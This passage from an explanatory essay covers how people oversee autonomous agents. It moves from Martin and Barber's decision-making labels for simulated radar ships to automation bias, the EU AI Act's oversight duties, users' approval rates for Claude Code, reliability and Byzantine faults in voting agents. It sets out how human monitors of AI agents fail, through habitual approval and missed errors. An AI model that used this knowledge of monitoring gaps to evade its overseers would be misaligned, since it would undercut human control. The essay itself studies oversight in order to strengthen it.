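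A designer could come closer by splitting the work into two goals, with the ships deciding by consensus how to draft a plan and the officer acting as master for carrying it out. But this gives the officer too much power, because a master can order any frequencies, while an approver can only accept or refuse the ones proposed. It also doesn't make the ships wait for the officer's answer, because frameworks for different goals can operate at the same time and neither triple requires that answer to come first.

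A monitor makes no decisions and carries out no tasks until something goes wrong, so they belong in neither D nor C, and the ships' triple is the same with or without them. The notation can partly describe what happens after the monitor steps in, because Martin and Barber include an empty framework, with no decision-makers and no agents bound to comply, for a goal that nobody is deciding about. But it doesn't show who had the right to empty the framework. An empty framework is also not the same as a safe stop, since the radars could go on transmitting at their last frequencies.

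Martin and Barber knew of at least part of this gap. In one sentence on future work, they suggest that a more expressive notation could include veto power, requirements for members to exchange information, and "specific supervision or check-off requirements". These make up most of an approver's role, but the list doesn't include a right to stop the system.

### Would unequal votes help?

Treating strength as a number of votes is one way to test whether the unequal strengths in Martin and Barber's earlier notation would give the officer a veto.

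Each ship has one vote. The officer is an approver only if a plan needs support from both the officer and at least two of the three ships. The next table compares several numbers of votes for the officer, first with a simple majority and then with a higher threshold.

| Officer's votes | Votes needed to pass | Three ships without the officer | Officer and one ship | Officer and two ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
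| 1 | 3 of 4 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 4 of 7 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only the last row gives the right result. With three votes and a simple majority, the officer has a veto but can also impose a plan with only one ship's support. With four votes, the officer can do so without any ship's support and is effectively a master.

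The second and last rows give the officer the same strength, but the ships can overrule the officer in only one of them because the voting thresholds differ. The triple does not include this threshold, so unequal strengths can produce a proper veto only if the designer also records the voting rule.

The consensus design in the radar experiment has no suitable place for an officer who acts as a monitor. The group waits for every member's proposal, so an officer with any role in it would halt it by staying silent, whereas a monitor's silence is supposed to let the ships carry on. An officer outside the group could not vote to stop it. The ships would need a different rule, under which a plan goes ahead unless the officer objects within a certain time.

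### If the master is a person

Even as master, an officer would have less control than the title suggests, because any ship can leave its current arrangement without permission if it predicts much less interference under another.

Suppose the officer keeps ship 2 on a poor frequency to leave another one clear for a rescue helicopter. The ships' records of past performance contain nothing about helicopters. If those records show that ships in this situation usually suffer much less interference when they decide alone, ship 2 may leave that frequency. A human master is especially useful when they know something that the agents' measure of performance omits, but the rule gives no weight to that knowledge.

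A designer could prevent this by raising the penalty for leaving the officer to at least 1. The benefit in Martin and Barber's desirability rule can't exceed 1, because interference can't be negative, so leaving would never be worthwhile for any ship.

That would create the opposite problem, because a ship would remain bound to an officer who had died or lost radio contact, just when Martin and Barber wanted followers to take the initiative. A system with a human master needs different rules for disagreement and loss of contact, but in the experiments the penalty for leaving a shared framework was the same in both cases.

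The officer may also have trouble taking command in the first place, because a monitor who sees a problem and wants to become master needs every ship's agreement. That rule doesn't work for an emergency override, which can't depend on the consent of the system it is meant to override.

### Crews and life-support agents

In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues describe a NASA project designed around people. It is for the crew of a space vehicle and the programs that control its equipment, such as the systems that clean the air and recover water. The programs would run mostly by themselves. Crew members would spend most of their time on other work, such as science, but remain "on call" for unusual situations.

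The groups are loosely coordinated. Each member has a separate role, a central plan assigns the activities, and safeguards keep one member's unplanned actions from interfering with another's work. The designers observed that people and control programs in space operations are too specialised to exchange jobs freely. The simulated ships, by contrast, had identical abilities, so any of them could be master.

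Every crew member has a software assistant called an ARIEL agent. The Electric Elves project had also given each person an assistant, but Schreckenghost and colleagues needed theirs to connect people with a further group of agents, the control programs. An ARIEL agent has several jobs:

- **Notification.** It works out which events its user needs to know about and how to tell them, based on the user's role, location and preferences. The user's preferences can't switch off notices that the organisation requires.
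- **Command.** It checks whether its user is authorised to give a command, resolves conflicts between crew members who are commanding the same equipment, and prepares the automation for manual control.
- **Tasks and interruptions.** It tracks which manual tasks its user has finished, reminds them of deadlines, and helps to manage several activities at once.

The designers were also studying how to limit a crew member's authority according to a command's effects, for example whether it would affect a whole system or only part of one. Separate programs check for equipment faults and for potentially harmful crew actions. People can override the automation at their discretion.

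This design separates being informed, being authorised and taking control. An astronaut who has no part in running the water system can hear about a fault, confirm that they have authority over the equipment, and take over. The triple would include the astronaut only at the last step, when they become a decision-maker.

ARIEL still lacks a human approver. Its authorisation service checks whether people may give commands to the programs, but it doesn't make the programs ask people before they act. For that, Schreckenghost and colleagues point to *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001), which describes agents that follow a user's preferences about when to ask for permission or advice. Myers and Morley designed their framework for one human supervisor directing a community of agents, and held that the supervisor must be able to guide the agents and understand their progress.

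The NASA paper presents a design and a list of research problems but no evaluation yet, so it can't show that crews would oversee such a system well. The way roles are assigned also calls for caution, because the automatic planner could change how much a crew member can oversee. Either the crew or the planner can reassign roles, and a crew member's role determines which events they hear about and what they need to command.

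### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act gives a more complete list of what an overseer must be able to do. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the warships, but its list is still useful for testing the labels.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

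The next table compares Article 14's five requirements with the Texas labels and the NASA design, which is about two decades older than the Act.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Do the labels express it? | Does the NASA design provide for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | No | Partly: programs detect faults and notify the crew |
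| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | No | No |
| Interpret its output correctly | No | Partly: the crew should get an integrated view of the equipment |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Partly: a human master can replace one order with another | Yes: the crew can override the automation |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Partly: a human master can intervene by giving orders | Partly: the crew can take manual control, but the design has no general stop procedure |

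The first three requirements concern what a person knows and how they think, which the labels were not meant to describe. The labels cover part of the last two requirements, but only if the overseer is already a master. No label describes an officer who lets the ships decide and reverses a bad result afterwards, although the Act explicitly counts this as oversight.

Article 14 treats autonomy and oversight as different things, and requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Act's introductory text describes autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement. A command-driven system whose master is another program could therefore be highly autonomous in the Act's sense and need correspondingly strong oversight.

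The Act also contains a check-off requirement. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, its operator may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt. The closest triple would put both checkers in D and in C, as a true consensus of two. But the triple would be the same if one checker's approval were enough, or if the two discussed the match and decided jointly without checking it separately.

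## How well do people supervise highly automated systems?

An officer with the right to stop the three ships can use it only after noticing that something is wrong. Psychologists and engineers have doubted for decades that a person whose main job is to watch will notice, mainly because of what they have seen in aircraft, cars and industrial plants.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The classic argument is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but leave operators the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

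Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

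The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Operators have no time to do this in an emergency. If a master agent fails after choosing the ships' frequencies for hours, the officer may know how to tune a radar but not which frequencies the master has already tried.

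Monitoring an automated system is difficult too. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for its effects until the fault is too large to compensate for.

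Bainbridge's most far-reaching objection is that a person has "an impossible task" when monitoring a computer that decides faster than people and takes more factors into account. The person can't check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the person's judgement should prevail.

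That conclusion is too strong for some systems, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. An officer may be unable to find the best frequencies for three ships but can still see from the interference readings that the current ones are bad. The argument is more convincing where a bad decision has no visible effect until much later.

Bainbridge suggests several remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If they have to check individual decisions, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Automatic systems should fail obviously. Where a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. These measures cost money, and Bainbridge points out that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their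 operators get the least practice.

### Lost awareness and automation bias

Later researchers studied two of these problems under separate names. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An officer who sets every frequency by hand picks up much of this knowledge while working, but one who only receives reports has to make a separate effort to get it and may stop trying after months without a fault.

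Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the computer gave no warning, as when an officer overlooks rising interference because no alarm has sounded. In an error of commission, a person follows the computer's bad advice, as when the officer approves a frequency that clashes with the fishing boat's radar even though the boat is on the display.

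Deferring to the computer and losing track of the ships are separate problems, and an officer can have either one without the other.

Evidence from studies of drivers is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload in partially automated cars, while others found about the same level as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

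### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to test whether such problems grow as machines do more. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, or if it also took over later functions, such as selecting an action.

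The original experiments rarely reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by people's results. They counted statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

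| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Performance improved |
| Performance after the automation failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 | Performance got worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Workload fell, but the evidence was borderline |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Awareness fell |

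In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The averages measure how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how much worse people performed. Individual experiments also varied. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, four found no effect and two found that it improved.

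The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to select or carry out actions. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This may be because choosing an action makes people keep track of the situation. If so, an officer who receives a computer's estimate of interference but still picks the frequency would be better prepared for a failure than one who receives a recommended frequency.

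This is the meta-analysis's most useful finding for designers, but the evidence for it is weak. Onnasch and colleagues looked for the boundary after seeing their main results. At least two of the six experiments did not measure performance after a failure, so the figure of −0.90 comes from at most four experiments.

The meta-analysis also gives little support to the idea that a medium degree of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefit in routine work and some extra risk after a failure. The right degree therefore depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a slow or clumsy takeover would cause.

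### Professional crews in a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of these 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the four, got worse in another and showed no effect in the other two. The three that measured situation awareness found no effect on it.

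Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the prediction with licensed crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear control room. The crews ran realistic test procedures on a pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that situation awareness rose with more automation, and that the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

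Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computerised procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The awareness test asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings indicated that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
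- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference in performance.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and continued to warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work was lacking.

The first objection matters most because it means the two sides were partly studying different events. The ships' equivalent of the valve is a broken transmitter, and their equivalent of the procedure system is the agent that chooses the frequencies. An agent that is working properly might well help an officer deal with a broken transmitter. But if the agent itself starts choosing bad frequencies, the officer has to notice and manage without its help.

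| | Typical experiment in the meta-analysis | Control-room experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | Students with brief training | Licensed crews |
| Setting | Laboratory task | Full simulator with realistic procedures |
| What failed | The automation | A valve, while the automation kept working |
| Awareness | Questions about the current situation, or errors that showed a lack of awareness | Ratings of which readings were important |
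| Routine performance | Measured in 16 of the 18 experiments | Not measured |

The professionals' expertise could explain the different results, but so could the kind of failure or the test of awareness. The crews may also have done better because they faced a stuck valve in every scenario, so after the first one they had reason to expect another. A better test would give professional crews an automated system that made a rare, unexpected mistake, then ask them about the plant's state just before they noticed the mistake.

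Until then, the meta-analysis is weak evidence of how trained crews will perform, and the control-room result gives designers no reason to assume that they will cope when the automation itself is wrong.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Attentive and well-trained supervisors still have limited time. Researchers who study human-robot teams use a figure called fan-out to estimate how many agents one person can manage:

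fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a ship's agent can work for 10 minutes before it needs the officer, who then spends 2 minutes on it. Fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6, because the officer can deal with five other ships while the first works alone. Supervising all six leaves the officer no spare time.

Six is an upper limit, reached only if the ships need attention in perfect rotation and the officer can switch between them instantly. If the officer needs an extra minute to recall what each ship was doing, each interaction takes 3 minutes. Fan-out then falls to 10/3 + 1 = 4.3, so the officer can manage four ships.

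Ships also have to wait if they need attention at irregular times. In a simple queueing model, each ship runs alone for a random time averaging 10 minutes, then needs the officer for a random time averaging 2 minutes. With six ships, the average wait is nearly 3 minutes, even though the officer is idle about a fifth of the time because no ship needs help. With three ships, the average wait falls to about 45 seconds.

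Simultaneous failures lower the limit further. If all six ships need help at the same moment, the last one waits 10 minutes for the officer's attention. If a ship can safely wait only 3 minutes, the officer can reach the first immediately and the second after 2 minutes, but the third would wait 4. The safe limit is therefore two ships, a third of the original estimate.

Fan-out also shows only whether the officer has time for each ship, not whether the officer understands it. A ship that needed 2 minutes of attention every 10 hours would have a fan-out of 301, but an officer supervising 301 such ships would know very little about any of them, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

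How the ships share decisions affects how much the officer has to check. The next table assumes that ships working under a master or by consensus are in groups of three, and that each group or independent ship needs attention every 10 minutes. It also assumes that checking one frequency takes 2 minutes, as does a quick look at a group's total interference.

| Design | What the officer checks | Minutes per interaction | Limit | Ships covered |
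|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally autonomous | One ship's frequency | 2 | 6 ships | 6 |
| Command-driven, under a master | The group's total interference | 2 | 6 groups | 18 |
| Command-driven, under a master | All three frequencies | 6 | 2 groups | 6 |
| True consensus | All three frequencies in the winning plan | 6 | 2 groups | 6 |
| True consensus | All three frequencies in all three proposals | 18 | 1 group | 3 |

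A master lets the officer cover three times as many ships only if the officer checks less about each one. A consensus group can save the officer as much time if the officer looks only at the group's total interference. Reading all the proposals could show the officer why the ships disagreed, but it would take so long that the officer could supervise only one group.

If the ships need approval before they retune, a delay holds up one locally autonomous ship but all three members of a group. But a storm that affected all six ships could produce six requests if they worked independently and only two if they worked in groups.

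### How people supervise AI agents

Users of AI agents also have to choose between checking every action and letting the agent work on its own. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs programs for users, who can approve its actions one at a time or automatically and can interrupt it while it works.

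Anthropic published a study in February 2026 of how users supervise an AI agent. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Blockchain News reports that this share rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These users seem to have moved from approving each step towards watching and stepping in, or from approver towards observer in Feng and colleagues' terms. That could be a sensible use of their attention. But once approval is automatic, interrupting is the main way to intervene, so a higher interruption rate does not prove that experienced users watch more closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

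*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study's own text as republished by The Greek Courier, gives another possible reason for the change. Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve every action, so some users may have adjusted the product to give it the greater independence they already wanted. Anthropic also concluded that users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. That conclusion depends partly on tests of how difficult a task a model can complete, which do not measure how much damage its mistakes would do if nobody checked them.

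Anthropic's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users accepted 97% of the agent's permission requests, a more direct measure of approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 97% approval rate cannot show whether people read the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of which are harmful, and its user refuses 30. Those 30 could include both harmful requests or neither. An attentive user and a careless one could have the same approval rate, so a more useful measure would be the share of harmful requests that users refuse.

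Anthropic used the approval rate to argue for auto mode, in which Claude works for longer stretches without stopping for manual approval. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. These results come from the product's developer, and the customers who adopted auto mode may have differed from those who did not. Matching manual review is also less impressive if people often approve actions out of habit, as Anthropic suggests.

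Researchers could measure attention directly by adding harmless but clearly wrong requests and counting how many users refuse them. Bainbridge warned against a similar idea, artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. A short trial with consenting users would reduce that problem, but people who expect false requests may read more carefully than usual.

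## What do the categories leave out about reliability?

Labels such as "master" and "true consensus" don't indicate how often a system goes wrong, which partly determines how closely someone needs to watch it. An officer who checks nothing may come to no harm for years if the ships nearly always choose good frequencies, but even a very attentive officer may be overwhelmed if the ships often choose bad ones.

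### Reliability, availability and safety

Engineers call a computer system dependable if people can justifiably trust the service it delivers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides dependability into several attributes, including reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service) and safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment). Krishnan (2003), in the course slides *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, expresses reliability as the probability that a system survives from time 0 to time t. A reliability figure is therefore of little use without the length of the period. It also depends on the conditions, since an agent that works for a month on the open sea may fail within an hour in a crowded strait.

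A system can be highly available but unreliable. Suppose the agent on ship 1 loses control of its radar for one second every hour, while the agent on ship 2 works for a year and then breaks down for two days. Ship 1's agent is available 99.97% of the time and ship 2's about 99.5%. But ship 1's agent is certain to fail during a one-day voyage, while ship 2's will probably get through it.

Safety depends on what a failure leads to. Losing the radar for a second may be harmless on a quiet day and disastrous when a missile is approaching. Avizienis and colleagues note that safety and availability can conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other. For example, a lift that stops whenever a sensor reading looks odd is very safe but often out of service.

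Avizienis and colleagues also separate faults, errors and failures. A broken position sensor on a ship is a fault. The wrong position in the agent's memory is an error, and the interference when the agent picks a bad frequency is a failure. An error doesn't always cause a failure, because a new reading may replace the wrong position before the agent uses it. But a failure on one ship can cause an error on another, such as when ship 1 sends ship 2 a false position.

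### What a label does not record

Two groups with the same triple (D, G, C) can differ in how often their decisions are right, whether their members make the same mistakes at the same time, how soon anyone notices a mistake, and whether anyone can undo it.

The performance measure in the radar experiment doesn't separate these differences either, because Martin and Barber averaged interference over each run, which combines the size, frequency and duration of mistakes in one number. A group with a constant interference of 5 would have the same average as a group with an interference of 100 for a twentieth of the time and none for the rest. The first group's radar would always be slightly worse, while the second's would sometimes be nearly blind.

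The time it takes to notice a mistake can matter as much as the number of mistakes. Suppose two locally autonomous ships each choose a frequency once an hour, and each chooses badly 10% of the time. On ship 1, a bad choice sets off a warning, and the agent corrects it after a minute. On ship 2, nothing detects the mistake, so it lasts until the next decision. Over 1,000 hours, ship 1 has about 100 minutes of interference and ship 2 about 100 hours. Both ships have a 90% chance of getting through a given hour without a failure, but ship 1 is available 99.8% of the time and ship 2 only 90%.

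Avizienis and colleagues call a failure "signalled" if the system detects it and warns the user, and "unsignalled" if it doesn't. A warning system can also go wrong by missing a failure or raising a false alarm.

Once someone notices a mistake, the system may be able to go back to an earlier state, which engineers call rollback. A ship can easily return to its old frequency, but it can't go back and detect an aircraft it missed in the meantime. The same bad frequency could therefore be a minor failure or a catastrophic one. Avizienis and colleagues call a failure minor if the harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if it is orders of magnitude greater.

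### How each design tends to fail

A master makes the whole group depend on one agent's picture of the world. Moore calls central control a single point of failure and adds that leaders can lose track of local conditions if their followers don't report to them. But too many reports can overwhelm a leader.

A lost link can do damage even when the master's plan is sound. Suppose ship 1, the master, plans to take ship 3's frequency and move ship 3 to another. The master retunes before its followers do, so a radio failure between the two changes leaves both radars on the same frequency, which is worse than if neither had changed.

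A group can prepare for the loss of a leader by having another agent ready to take over. Martin and Barber describe STEAM, a teamwork program used with simulated attack helicopters, whose agents watched for teammates that failed. If the scout helicopter crashed into a hill before surveying its area, the team could give the scout's role to another helicopter. A backup helps less when the master's model of the world is wrong, because the master keeps sending orders and may appear to be working normally.

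A consensus group is slow, so its ships may agree on a good plan for positions they have already left. Avizienis and colleagues classify this as a timing failure, whereas a content failure means the answer itself is wrong. Voting can correct a content failure if only one member is wrong, but not if all three ships have the same outdated entry for the fishing boat's frequency.

Locally autonomous ships can interfere with each other even when each makes a sensible choice. Suppose ships 1 and 2 are both on frequency A, and frequency B is free. Each ship correctly calculates that moving to B would end the interference if the other stayed on A. Both move, interfere with each other on B, and then both move back to A.

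Fixed rules could keep the ships doing this indefinitely. Martin and Barber's ships each had a one-in-four chance of staying on their current frequency, which would eventually break the pattern. If each ship moves with probability ¾, the chance that only one moves is 2 × ¾ × ¼, or 37.5% in each phase.

### Three agents that are each right 90% of the time

Voting is most useful when agents make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each choose between a right plan and a wrong one, and each is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one agent makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is right if all three agents are right or if exactly two are:

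0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The group is therefore right 97.2% of the time. It makes 28 wrong decisions in 1,000, while a single agent would make 100.

The assumption that components fail independently is hard to meet. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that failures with a shared cause can defeat the purpose of having spare components, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading the development of methods for analysing such failures. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar, for example in manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Three ships running the same program in the same waters would fit that description well.

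The simplest way to include shared causes is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's software documentation page *Beta Factor Model*.

Suppose half of each agent's errors are common to all three. A common cause then misleads the whole group in 5% of decisions. In the other 95%, each agent goes wrong by itself with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.0526, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. The chance that the majority is right is now:

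0.95 × (0.9474³ + 3 × 0.9474² × 0.0526) ≈ 0.942

Sharing half the errors lowers the figure from 97.2% to about 94.2%, which roughly doubles the number of wrong decisions. Adding more agents doesn't help much. Five agents with independent errors would be right 99.1% of the time, but five that shared half their errors would be right only 94.9% of the time. No number of agents could raise that above 95%, because the common cause makes them all wrong at once in the other 5% of cases.

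Giving the agents different designs may reduce shared errors. Avizienis and colleagues explain that identical copies can protect a system against physical breakdowns, assuming hardware components fail independently. A lasting design mistake affects every copy, so protecting against it requires separately designed versions that do the same job. Even these versions may not be fully independent, since separate teams can overlook the same thing.

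Now suppose that each of the three agents makes its own decision instead of voting, and one wrong decision spoils the result, as could happen when three locally autonomous ships choose their own frequencies. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or 72.9%.

The 97.2% for consensus and the 72.9% for local autonomy aren't directly comparable. The first is the chance that three agents get one question right by majority vote, even if one of them is wrong, while the second is the chance that three agents answering separate questions are all right. In a fairer comparison, the voting group would also settle all three questions, and its chance of getting them all right would be 0.972³, or 91.8%. That is still much better than 72.9%, but the agents have to produce nine answers instead of three.

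Shared errors also affect the two cases in opposite ways:

| Share of each agent's errors common to all three | At least two of the three are right | All three are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| Half | 94.2% | 80.8% |
| All | 90% | 90% |

When agents make their mistakes at the same time, fewer occasions are affected. This helps a group that needs every member to be right, but it hurts a group that votes, because voting relies on the other members being right when one is wrong. Designers who give their agents different programs to make votes more reliable could therefore make it less likely that a set of separate decisions will all be right.

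### Faulty agents that send conflicting messages

The majority calculation assumes that every ship counts the same votes. Suppose ship 2 votes for plan A and ship 3 votes for plan B. Ship 1 is faulty, and tells ship 2 that it votes for A but tells ship 3 that it votes for B. Ship 2 then counts two votes to one for A, and ship 3 counts two to one for B. They adopt different plans even though both follow the voting rule correctly.

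Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) analysed this kind of fault in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. They imagined generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors who send different messages to different generals. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine if the faulty component can behave in any way, including sending conflicting messages.

Lamport and colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to tolerate m such faults if its messages are unsigned. The procedure must ensure that all the sound members act on the same information, and that they correctly record what any sound member sends. Three ships can't guarantee this if one of them may be faulty. The reason becomes clear from what ship 2 hears in two cases:

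- **Ship 3 is faulty.** Ship 1 sends plan A to both other ships, but ship 3 tells ship 2 that it received plan B. Ship 2 has to record A, because ship 1 is sound and really sent A.
- **Ship 1 is faulty.** It sends plan A to ship 2 and plan B to ship 3. Ship 3 truthfully tells ship 2 that it received B.

Ship 2 receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to record A in both. By the same reasoning, ship 3 has to record B when ship 1 is faulty, so the two working ships disagree. Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, which have also led to false results. They refer readers to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper.

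A fourth ship solves the problem. Ship 1 sends its plan to the other three, which tell one another what they received, and each takes the majority of its three reports. If one of those three misreports the plan, the other two each still have two true reports and one false one, so the majority is still correct. If ship 1 is faulty, the other three all have the same set of reports, so they reach the same conclusion even if ship 1 sent each of them a different plan.

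Small consensus groups therefore have little protection. Of the group sizes Martin and Barber tested, three ships could tolerate no Byzantine faults, four to six could tolerate one, and seven or eight could tolerate two. Even those limits require the ships to compare what they received. The radar ships had no procedure for this and did not need one, because no ship in the experiment sent contradictory messages.

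The extra checking requires many more messages. Four ships need 9 messages to share one ship's plan reliably and 36 to share all four plans, compared with 12 if every ship accepts the plans it receives without checking them. Seven ships that had to tolerate two faults would need 1,092 messages instead of 42, unless they combined some messages.

Signed messages remove the 3m + 1 limit if nobody can forge a sound member's signature and everyone can check it. Three ships can then cope with one faulty member. If ship 1 signs two conflicting plans, ships 2 and 3 can show each other the signatures, conclude that ship 1 is faulty, and apply the same fixed rule to choose what to do.

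Ships also have to handle missing messages. A group can treat a missing message as a vote for a default plan, but only if it can tell that the message is missing. According to Lamport and colleagues, this requires a limit on how long messages take and closely synchronized clocks.

The parts of a system can agree and still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solutions can make every processor use the same input, even if that input is meaningless. They also argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That is reasonable if the generals' opinions are the only guide to which plan is better. But three sound ships with poor information might split two to one between a good set of frequencies and a terrible one, and a faulty ship could then tip the result.

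The guarantee also assumes that sound members follow the procedure exactly, which is hard to ensure with language models. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents can fail to agree even when they are large enough to meet the 3m + 1 condition.

### Two groups with one label

Two hypothetical groups of three ships each decide by true consensus and have the same triple, ({1, 2, 3}, {g1, g2, g3}, {1, 2, 3}). Every ship in both groups picks the better of two plans 90% of the time, and no ship sends conflicting messages. In group A, the ships run the same program on the same data and always make the same mistakes. In group B, separate teams wrote the ships' programs, each ship has its own sensors, and the ships' errors are independent.

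| In 1,000 decisions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 28 |
| Wrong decisions with a split vote | 0 | 27 |
| Wrong decisions with a unanimous vote | 100 | 1 |
| Right decisions with a split vote | 0 | 243 |

An officer could make the difference much larger by checking every split vote. In group B, the officer would check 270 decisions, 243 of which were right, and would have a chance to catch 27 of the 28 mistakes. In group A, the ships never disagree, so the officer would check nothing and miss all 100 mistakes.

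Group B would still be far too unreliable for some uses. The lecture slides *Dependability foundations* give a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ as a design target in avionics, where engineers usually count failures per hour of flight. If group B made one decision an hour, its rate of wrong decisions would be 28 million times the target. Three flight computers that met the target and decided by equal vote would also be a true consensus.

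## What happens when the agents are language models?

Developers now build teams made up entirely of language-model agents. In each agent, a model such as GPT-5 or Claude chooses each step, and the program around it lets it search the web, run code or send messages. The agents in a team often run the same model, so they may resemble group A, whose ships always made the same mistakes, more than group B.

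### Orchestrators, debaters and parallel workers

Three designs are common. In the first, an orchestrator divides the work, assigns the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. In the second, peers criticise one another's answers and then vote. In the third, agents work in parallel without contact, and a program merges their answers.

| Team design | Closest Texas label | Where the match is loose |
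|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | Master and command-driven | A sub-agent usually decides for itself how to do the task it receives |
| Peers that debate and vote | True consensus | The vote often just selects an answer, which leaves no plan for the members to carry out |
| Parallel agents with merged answers | None | No agent decides about the whole answer |

The first mismatch is the same one that arose with the thermostat. A sub-agent told to find a company's debts is command-driven with respect to the report the orchestrator is compiling, but it may be locally autonomous in how it searches.

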